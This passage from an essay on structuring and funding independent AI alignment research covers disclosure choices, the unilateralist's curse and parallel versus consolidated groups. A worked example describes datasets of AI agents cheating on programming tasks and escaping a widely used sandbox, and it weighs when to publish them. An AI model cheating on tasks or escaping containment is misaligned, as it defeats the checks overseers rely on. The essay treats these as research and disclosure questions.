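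Choosing the material carefully at the start is safer, though it takes more work. In June 2025 EleutherAI released the Common Pile, which contains only openly licensed text. Its paper *The Common Pile v0.1* describes how the group consulted legal experts to decide which licences were open enough. There may also be less new material to choose from. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025) cites warnings of a "data winter" in which organisations open less of their data for reuse, while developers who train on text copied from the web face more legal challenges.

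### The unilateralist's curse

A group that weighs these drawbacks may still decide wrongly, and the risk of a mistaken release grows when several groups hold the same result. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Each group's estimate of whether publishing would do more good than harm contains some error. If any group can publish alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, and it is likely to have overestimated the net benefit.

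Suppose publishing a result would do harm, and each group that holds it has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmless and publishing it. If n groups judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Groups that hold the result | Chance that somebody publishes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

To bring the risk for ten groups back down to 5%, each would have to make the mistake only about 0.5% of the time. Real groups read the same papers and talk to the same people, so their judgments aren't independent, and the risk for ten groups would probably be between 5% and 40%.

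Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish experiments suggesting that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris published anyway. Szilard and Fermi then saw little point in holding back their own papers.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that groups in this position give some weight to one another's judgement. The groups could, for example, discuss the result before anyone publishes, or agree to follow the majority. If six of the ten groups had to agree to publication, they would almost never publish a harmful result by mistake, as long as their errors were independent.

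Letting every group veto publication would go too far, because the most cautious group would then decide. If a result is worth publishing and each of ten groups independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one will veto it about 40% of the time. Most alignment papers don't need any such procedure, because publishing them would do little harm even if the optimists were mistaken. The unilateralist's curse matters for the few results that could do serious and lasting harm.

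Sometimes another group is bound to publish a result sooner or later, but a few months' delay may still be useful if somebody can prepare a defence in the meantime. Some researchers will argue that holding back achieves nothing because others will publish anyway, but every group that has the result can make the same argument, including groups that would have kept quiet if the others had.

### Between open and closed

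The simplest compromise is to delay public release. In October 2026 Biohub, a nonprofit research institute backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, announced a $1.8 billion programme with US government agencies to produce data for AI models of cells. Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs joined with $300 million between them. Commercial funders will have a year's exclusive access before the data becomes public, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*. Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, said companies need some incentive to take part.

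The arrangement is reasonable if the companies would otherwise have stayed out, since data that arrives a year late is better than no data. But Williams's study suggests that even a temporary restriction can do lasting damage, and AI changes more in a year than genetics did. A group whose donors don't want exclusive access has no reason to copy the delay. It does have a reason to wait if it finds a security flaw, because the people responsible for the software need time to fix it.

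Gated access requires researchers to apply, identify themselves or accept conditions before downloading something. It keeps out casual misuse and gives the publisher a list of people to contact if it finds a problem. But it can't stop an approved user from leaking a file, and it discourages some of the people it is supposed to admit. Celera's conditions were fairly mild for academics, who could use its data for free if they agreed not to sell or redistribute it. Research on the genes in that data still suffered, though the stricter conditions for companies may have caused some of the damage.

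A private test set protects a benchmark by keeping some or all of the questions secret. The publisher runs the test itself and reports the scores. Outsiders then can't look for faulty questions, which matters because many faults remained in SWE-bench after experts had checked it. The questions also don't stay completely secret when the model belongs to a lab, because the tester usually has to send them to the lab's computers. A sensible compromise is to publish a sample of the questions and let a few outside experts inspect the rest.

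Resolution has chosen review before release. Its default is to publish openly and quickly, "subject to dual-use review". The founders favour openness partly because it makes collaboration with other organisations more productive. In their launch post, they didn't explain who would review results or what would lead them to withhold one. The choice of reviewers matters because those who work for the group tend to share its optimism, so they offer less protection against the unilateralist's curse than outsiders would.

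Speed will be a problem too, since Resolution plans to have AI models do much of its research. If it produces 200 results a year and a proper review takes two days, reviewing them all would take 400 working days, nearly two people's full-time work. Screening every result with a half-hour checklist and properly reviewing only 10 of them would take about 33 working days (100 hours of screening and 20 days of review). But a dangerous result that passed the checklist would get no further scrutiny.

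Base Labs' promise to publish without exception avoids all this work. It also keeps a group from using a dual-use review to bury results that are merely embarrassing. But such a promise is hard to defend for a group that might find a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards. The group could better protect against abuse of the review by announcing whenever it withholds something and giving the general reason, much as METR lists what it can't discuss about Anthropic.

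### A worked decision

Suppose a small group has collected 10,000 records of AI agents working on programming tasks and has marked every place where an agent cheated. Other researchers could use the records to build systems that detect cheating. The group thinks that 20 other groups would use the dataset and save $100,000 each, so publishing everything would save those groups about $2 million in total.

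Most of the records (8,500) contain nothing sensitive. Labs might train on them without paying, but the most likely result is agents that cheat less, which the group's donors want. There is some risk that a lab will produce agents that only hide their cheating better. The group decides to publish these records immediately, along with its code and a note on the detection methods that failed.

The group has set aside another 1,000 records to test detectors. It publishes 100 as a sample and keeps 900 private, because if it published them all, developers could train on them and the scores would soon mean little. It asks two outside researchers to check the private records, since about 150 would need correcting if a sixth were faulty, as in the audited part of SWE-bench.

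Another 200 records include the names and email addresses of real programmers. Leaving these records out would cost other groups about $40,000 in value, or 2% of the total. A person could remove the personal details by hand in about 15 minutes per record, or 50 hours in all, which would cost $5,000 at $100 an hour. The group pays for this and publishes the cleaned records a few weeks later. It doesn't rely on software alone, because a program that caught 99% of 2,000 personal details would still leave 20 permanently public.

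The last 300 records are the hardest to decide on. In each, an agent escapes from a widely used sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep it away from other computers. These records are especially instructive, and the group values them at $100,000. But it thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody would use them to do $5 million of damage, an expected loss of $500,000. It therefore reports the flaw to the sandbox's developers and waits three months for a fix. After that, the chance of serious misuse falls to 1% and the expected loss to $50,000. The records are then worth perhaps $80,000, so publishing them does more good than harm.

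| Records | Decision | When |
|---|---|---|
| 8,500 ordinary records | Publish with code and failed methods | At once |
| 1,000 test records | Publish 100; keep 900 private, with outside checks | At once |
| 200 with personal details | Remove the details by hand, then publish | After a few weeks |
| 300 sandbox escapes | Report the flaw, then publish if others agree | After the fix |

The decision about the escapes depends heavily on a guess about the possible damage. If the damage could reach $10 million, the expected loss after the fix would be $100,000, and the group should offer the records only to researchers it has approved. The group also learns that two other groups found the same flaw and chose to say nothing. They may know of computers that will never receive the fix, so the group should ask them before it publishes.

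## Many groups in parallel or a few large ones

In the example above, three groups separately found the same sandbox flaw, so two of them might seem to have wasted their effort. A funder could avoid such duplication by giving all its money to one large organisation, but it would then depend on that organisation succeeding. The argument for paying many groups to attack a problem at the same time has four premises:

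1. Nobody knows in advance which approach will work.
2. Attempts fail at least partly independently, so one group's failure doesn't doom the others.
3. One success is enough, because everyone can then use it.
4. Extra attempts are affordable, given what a success would be worth.

Nearly everyone in alignment research would agree that nobody knows what will work. Resolution's founders write that they know of no approach highly likely to succeed by itself. The rest of the argument is less certain, and much of it depends on numbers.

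### Nelson's fighter planes

The economist Richard Nelson worked out the argument at the RAND Corporation during the Cold War. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) concluded that the US Air Force had most to gain from competing projects when it wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which design was best and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost. Nelson published a version in 1961 with a numerical example, which Scherer (2011) extended in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

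In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter plane. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of being good, and tests of the prototype show whether it is good or poor. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes $100 million and 50 months.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90m | 58 months |
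| Two at once | $88m | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91m | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80m | 66 months |

A second prototype more than pays for itself, because it cuts the chance of having only poor designs from 60% to 36%. A third prototype costs more than it saves but delivers the plane sooner. Three prototypes were best if each month of delay cost $1 million, as Nelson assumed.

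Scherer objected that Nelson had ignored the option of building prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good one. This plan is the cheapest but also the slowest. On these figures, building three at once is worth the extra money only if a month's delay costs more than about $540,000.

The choice therefore depends on how urgently people need the answer. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years should want rival approaches to start now, but someone with a thirty-year forecast can wait to see what the first group learns. In Scherer's calculations, when each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, spreading the attempts over two rounds was much more profitable than making them all at once, but a third or fourth round added little. An AI funder could make a similar compromise by holding back some money for groups that start after the early ones have reported.

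The best-known parallel programme is probably the American effort to build an atomic bomb. The government began with five methods of producing the material, and in May 1942 it expected each to cost about $100 million. Scherer notes that the ranking of the methods by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separating uranium in centrifuges was among the favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and the government cancelled the planned plant less than a year later. If it had backed only centrifuges, it would have lost that time. But the example is favourable to parallel work, since the government had an enormous budget and could easily tell whether a bomb worked.

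### What a tenth group adds

If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

Now suppose all ten groups rely on the same assumption, for example that methods which work on today's models will also work on far more capable ones. The assumption has a 50% chance of being false, in which case every group fails. If it is true, each group has a 20% chance of success. Each group's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%.

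| Number of groups | Chance of success if independent | Chance of success with a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

The tenth group adds 3.9 percentage points if the groups are independent, but only 1.3 if they share the assumption. At $20 million per group, that is about $5 million per percentage point in the first case and $15 million in the second. Funding more groups that share the assumption can never raise the total above 50%.

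Changing what some of the groups assume would help more. If five of the ten relied on a different assumption, with an independent 50% chance of being true, the total would rise from 45% to about 56% at no extra cost.

Independent AI groups probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Many get most of their money from Coefficient Giving and hire people who trained in the same fellowships or worked at the same few labs. If all these people have overlooked the same difficulty, adding another group of them won't help much. Sharing a funder also exposes the groups to the same financial risk. But their research plans differ. RESI's cryptographers could find a useful definition of safety even if LawZero failed to build an AI that reasons without acting.

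OpenAI gave a similar reason for supporting the Alignment Project. It wrote that "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" outside the labs will be especially important if today's dominant methods don't scale as expected. The project's range of fields, from economics and cognitive science to cryptography, therefore matters more than the number of grants it makes.

Groups that choose their own approaches may not diversify enough. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, modelled two research teams competing for a winner-take-all prize. If one team moves to a more unusual approach, the other becomes more likely to succeed where the first fails. Society benefits from this, but the team that moved gets nothing for it, so both teams choose approaches that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that academics "work on projects which are far too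 similar". *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* similarly concludes that uncertainty justifies some duplication, but that competing firms may duplicate too much.

Donor-funded groups compete less ruthlessly than firms racing for a patent, since several can win grants and praise for similar work. A funder doesn't need to care which group succeeds, so unlike the competitors, it can pay extra for an unusual approach.

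Sharing plans can also prevent accidental overlap. Scherer compared choosing research projects to throwing darts at a board with 100 targets. When he simulated 100 random throws, about 36 on average hit a target that an earlier throw had hit. Researchers who choose projects without knowing each other's plans will overlap in the same way.

Extra groups may also take scarce staff from one another, a loss their budgets don't include. And one success may not be enough. Suppose making AI safe takes two separate discoveries, and five groups look for each one. If each group independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of getting both discoveries is only about 17%. Somebody would then still have to combine them and persuade a frontier lab to use the result.

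### Kitcher's chemists

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a community of scientists should divide itself between a promising method and a less promising one. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by studying X-ray photographs or by building models and guessing. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist sensibly uses them, but if only model-building can reveal the structure, they will never find it.

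In the simpler version of his mathematics, a method that n people use has a chance of success equal to p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance it would have with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. With N people to divide between two methods, and assuming that the methods can't both succeed, the best number to put on the better method is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

For example, if there are 20 chemists, p is 40% for X-rays and 20% for model-building, and k is 0.2, the formula gives about 12 people for X-rays and eight for model-building. The community's chance of success is then 52%, compared with 39% if all 20 used X-rays.

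Kitcher concludes that ambition can help. If the chemists care only about winning a prize, some will leave the crowded method because they would compete with fewer people elsewhere. In this example, 15 would end up on X-rays and five on model-building, with a 51% chance of success. That is nearly as good as the best division, though slightly too many chemists choose the favoured method, much as Dasgupta and Maskin would predict.

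The result changes if a method needs a critical mass of people. In Kitcher's other version, the first few people add little, the next few add a lot and the last few add little again. Suppose an approach needs 20 people to reach its full 20% chance of success. By his formula, a team of five would have only a 3% chance. If four such teams worked on independent approaches, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 12%, so a single team of 20 would do better. But if five people were enough to give each approach its full 20% chance, the chance that at least one of the four teams would succeed would be 59%.

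A funder therefore has to ask how many people an approach needs before deciding how many groups to support. Three people with almost no equipment may be enough to develop a new idea in alignment theory, while building an AI system like LawZero's takes engineers and a lot of computing power.

The need for a critical mass of researchers also makes neglected approaches hard to start. A chemist who leaves a crowded method can't start a large project alone, so nobody leaves. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors could solve this problem by moving a whole team at once. A grant that pays for a full team can also solve it.

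### How much groups should tell one another

Groups that work in parallel still have to decide how closely to follow one another. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that close contact can make a scientific community less reliable. In the paper's main example, four medical researchers are considering a new treatment. They put the chance that it beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only two think it worth testing. The new treatment is better, but by chance both tests weakly suggest that it isn't.

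If the researchers share these results, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody tests the treatment again, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56%, and she would have continued testing. In this example, the chance of two misleading tests is 16%.

Zollman then simulated larger communities thousands of times. In some, each scientist heard from only two neighbours, while in others everyone heard from everyone. The poorly connected communities took much longer but found the better treatment more often, because a run of bad luck misled only a few people at a time.

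*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions and found that the advantage of poorly connected communities usually disappeared. In Zollman's simulations, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the poorly connected community's advantage was under two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and zero at 52.5%. Having fewer connections helped only when the community was small, the data were scarce and the two treatments were hard to tell apart.

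Even then, limited communication could be very slow. In communities of 100 researchers, with treatments as similar as Zollman's, full communication led to the right answer 99% of the time and limited communication 100%. Communities took an average of 20 rounds with full communication and 1,977 with limited communication.

Alignment theory resembles the hard cases, since it has few researchers and little decisive evidence. But a community that expects superintelligence within years can't accept anything like a hundredfold delay to avoid an occasional mistake. Rosenstock and her colleagues also point out a better remedy, in which some researchers read all the evidence but keep working on a theory that looks unpromising. Kitcher gives the historical example of the geologist Alexander du Toit. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could move continents, but du Toit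 kept developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right.

Independent groups with several years of funding are well suited to persisting with an approach after another group reports discouraging results. They can publish everything and still disagree about what to do next. Small groups on short grants may not be well suited to this, because such results could scare away their funder.

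Always copying the best available solution can also be a mistake. Wu (2024), in *Better than best*, simulated groups working on a complex problem. A group whose members each adopted a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform a group whose members always adopted the best one available. Members of the second group can all end up improving the same solution while a better one goes unexplored. These are simulations rather than observations of scientists, but they suggest that funders shouldn't push every group towards whatever looks best this year.

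### The evidence on team size

Research on real teams relies mainly on citations. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans published *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, a study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it was based on. If 50 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its sources, and 40 cite only the sources, the new paper's disruption score is (50 − 10) / 100, or 0.4. A paper that merely extends earlier work tends to have a negative score, because later papers cite it alongside its sources.

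Small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams more often developed recent and popular ideas. The pattern also appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so original people's preference for small teams doesn't fully explain it. Small teams drew on older and less popular research, and their successes usually took longer to attract attention. That delay could matter a lot for alignment research if little time remains.

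The study is good evidence that small and large teams differ, but it can't show that making a team smaller would make its work more original. Disruptive work also isn't always better. Somebody has to turn a new idea into a method that a frontier lab can use, and the study suggests that large teams are good at development.

It also studies the people who share credit for a piece of work, not their employers. A nonprofit with 80 staff can publish papers by teams of three. The findings therefore support small teams more than small organisations, and Resolution hopes to have small teams within a large organisation.

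### Resolution's case for size

Resolution's founders expect different areas of research to fill one another's gaps, and their merger with Timaeus is the main example. Timaeus's research might show when during training an intervention would most affect a model's behaviour, but it can't determine what that behaviour should be. Scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that are hard for people to check, might do so.

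In another of their examples, researchers who try to explain what models know have produced conjectures in complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to compute, that specialists in another part of the field may be able to resolve. They also suggest that ideas from very ambitious research programmes might improve ordinary language models long before the programmes succeed. If separate groups exchanged ideas only every six months, as the founders fear, they would do so six times in three years, compared with about 150 times for colleagues who met weekly.

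This argument addresses the problem that one success may not be enough. Two partial successes in separate groups achieve little if nobody notices that they fit together. But the founders' evidence is mostly their own experience of working together, and having just merged their teams, they are likely to favor merging. Separate groups could also talk more often through visits, joint projects and shared offices.

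The case for sharing costs is easier to check. If eight groups of ten researchers each spend $3 million a year on security and on engineers who maintain their research software, one organisation with 80 researchers might do the same work for $5 million in total. The $19 million saved each year would pay for more than 45 extra researchers at $400,000 each. A group that needs no unreleased models would save much less. Separate groups could also get some of the savings by renting a shared secure facility, though they would have to agree on who controls it.

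A large organisation can also move money between projects quickly. Resolution advertised in Astral Codex Ten for a chief operating officer who would help decide how to divide its capital among research bets and how to "sustain a culture of celebrating negative research results". An independent group may have to close if it concludes that its main idea has failed, so it has a strong reason to keep pursuing that idea. A team within Resolution could move to a better idea without anyone losing a job.

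### Keeping variety inside one organisation

A group can also lose the advantages of a small team as it grows. An organisation of 80 people has 3,160 possible pairs of colleagues. Dividing it into eight teams of ten leaves 360 pairs within teams, plus 28 pairs of team leaders. People then need to coordinate much less, but they may miss the unexpected conversations that the founders wanted.

Resolution uses a federated structure, in which research directors run their own areas, including hiring, within one organisation. The founders want to preserve the focus, strong opinions and ease of coordination of small groups. They haven't fixed the list of research areas, which will depend partly on the directors who join.

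Letting directors choose their own staff should protect variety better than letting them choose only their projects. If one person hired everyone, the teams might gradually adopt that person's idea of good research. But every director will report to Geoffrey Irving, and their areas will compete for the same central budget. Scherer warned that parallel attempts within a single organisation are likely to overlap if it favours certain broad approaches.

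The teams will also share a large assumption, because Resolution is relying heavily on AI to speed up its research. Its founders admit they aren't confident this will work in time. If it doesn't, all the teams will suffer, whatever their theories. Some human-led work would survive, but probably not enough to justify an organisation of this size. The teams are therefore closer to the ten groups with a shared assumption than the variety of their subjects suggests.

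The founders see an advantage in sharing this problem, because if one team discovers an obstacle to automation, the others can respond at once. But this only helps with obstacles that somebody notices. The risk that every team has the same blind spot is a better reason to have groups elsewhere. The founders seem to accept this, since they plan to work with sister organisations on other theories.

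### When AI does the research

AI research agents make extra attempts much cheaper, at least for problems with a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each failure without greatly harming the model's general abilities.

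The best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. These methods beat ideas from experienced researchers, and agents that began with human ideas did no better than those that began without them.

For this kind of problem, the number of groups matters less than the amount of computing power. One organisation that can run 500 attempts can replace ten that run 50 each, unless the ten would give their agents different instructions. A small group with enough computing power could also do work that used to require a large staff, so there is less reason for a group to have 80 people and more reason to share equipment and access to models.

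Many important alignment problems have no such benchmark. Researchers first have to decide which questions are worth asking, and AI models are much worse at this. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which models chose the better of two safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The model's result was barely distinguishable from chance, since random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%.

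Good judgement matters more as ideas become easier to generate. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 proposals, ten of them good. A reviewer who judges good and bad proposals correctly 60% of the time would approve six good ones and 396 bad ones. At 77%, the reviewer would approve about eight good ones and 228 bad ones. *TASTE* tested choices between pairs, so this example illustrates the problem but doesn't predict how a real reviewer would perform.

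Resolution's founders plan to let experienced people make many of these choices and to use theory and experiments as separate checks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are good, and each check passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. One check would leave 9 good proposals and 99 bad ones. A second, independent check would leave about 8 good and 10 bad. This is an advantage of employing theorists and experimenters together, but it would be much smaller if the same AI model did both checks and made the same mistake twice.

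Using the same models can also make separate groups less independent. Ten groups that ask one of the three leading labs' models for ideas may get similar suggestions, even if they have different founders and funders. The founders plan to have models check their work against models from other families, which should catch some errors. Human researchers with unusual backgrounds may also become more valuable if models give many groups similar ideas. An economist who joins alignment research brings questions that a model might not suggest, and can then use agents to pursue them.

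### Which tasks suit which arrangement

The right number of groups therefore depends on how much a task costs to start, how easily researchers can recognise success, and whether its parts have to fit together.

| Task | Suitable arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a new theory of alignment | Several small groups with different assumptions | A few people can start, and nobody knows which theory will work |
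| Combining partial results | One organisation, or teams that meet often | People have to notice which pieces fit together |
| Research with unreleased frontier models | A few large groups, or a shared secure facility | Security costs a lot even for a small team |
| Reducing a failure that benchmarks already measure | Any group with enough computing | AI agents can make many attempts |
| Assessing a frontier lab | At least two separate assessors, each with enough specialists | A second assessor can catch the first one's mistakes |
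| Checking an apparent breakthrough | A group that had no part in it | Its authors may share a mistaken assumption |

Nelson recommended parallel projects for the early, cheap stages of research, which suggests that funders should sometimes support many small groups first and expand the best ones later. For instance, a funder with $200 million could give ten groups $5 million each for two years, then divide the other $150 million among the three with the best results. If it gave everything to three groups at the start, it would have to choose them before seeing any of their work.

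This plan works only if two years is long enough to tell good research from bad. That is reasonable for software or experiments, but alignment theory may take longer, and the funder might reward whichever groups produced impressive results fastest. Groups would also have to start raising money well before the two years ended. A funder that expected superintelligence within three years might reasonably skip the trial and build a large organisation at once, as Coefficient Giving has done with Resolution.

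Even then, it would make sense to keep some money for outsiders. A grant of $5 million to a group that thinks Resolution's approach is wrong would equal about 3% of Resolution's maximum grant. Such a group might find a flaw that nobody at Resolution was looking for. If the work could produce dangerous results, the funder would also have to consider that each extra group might publish them.
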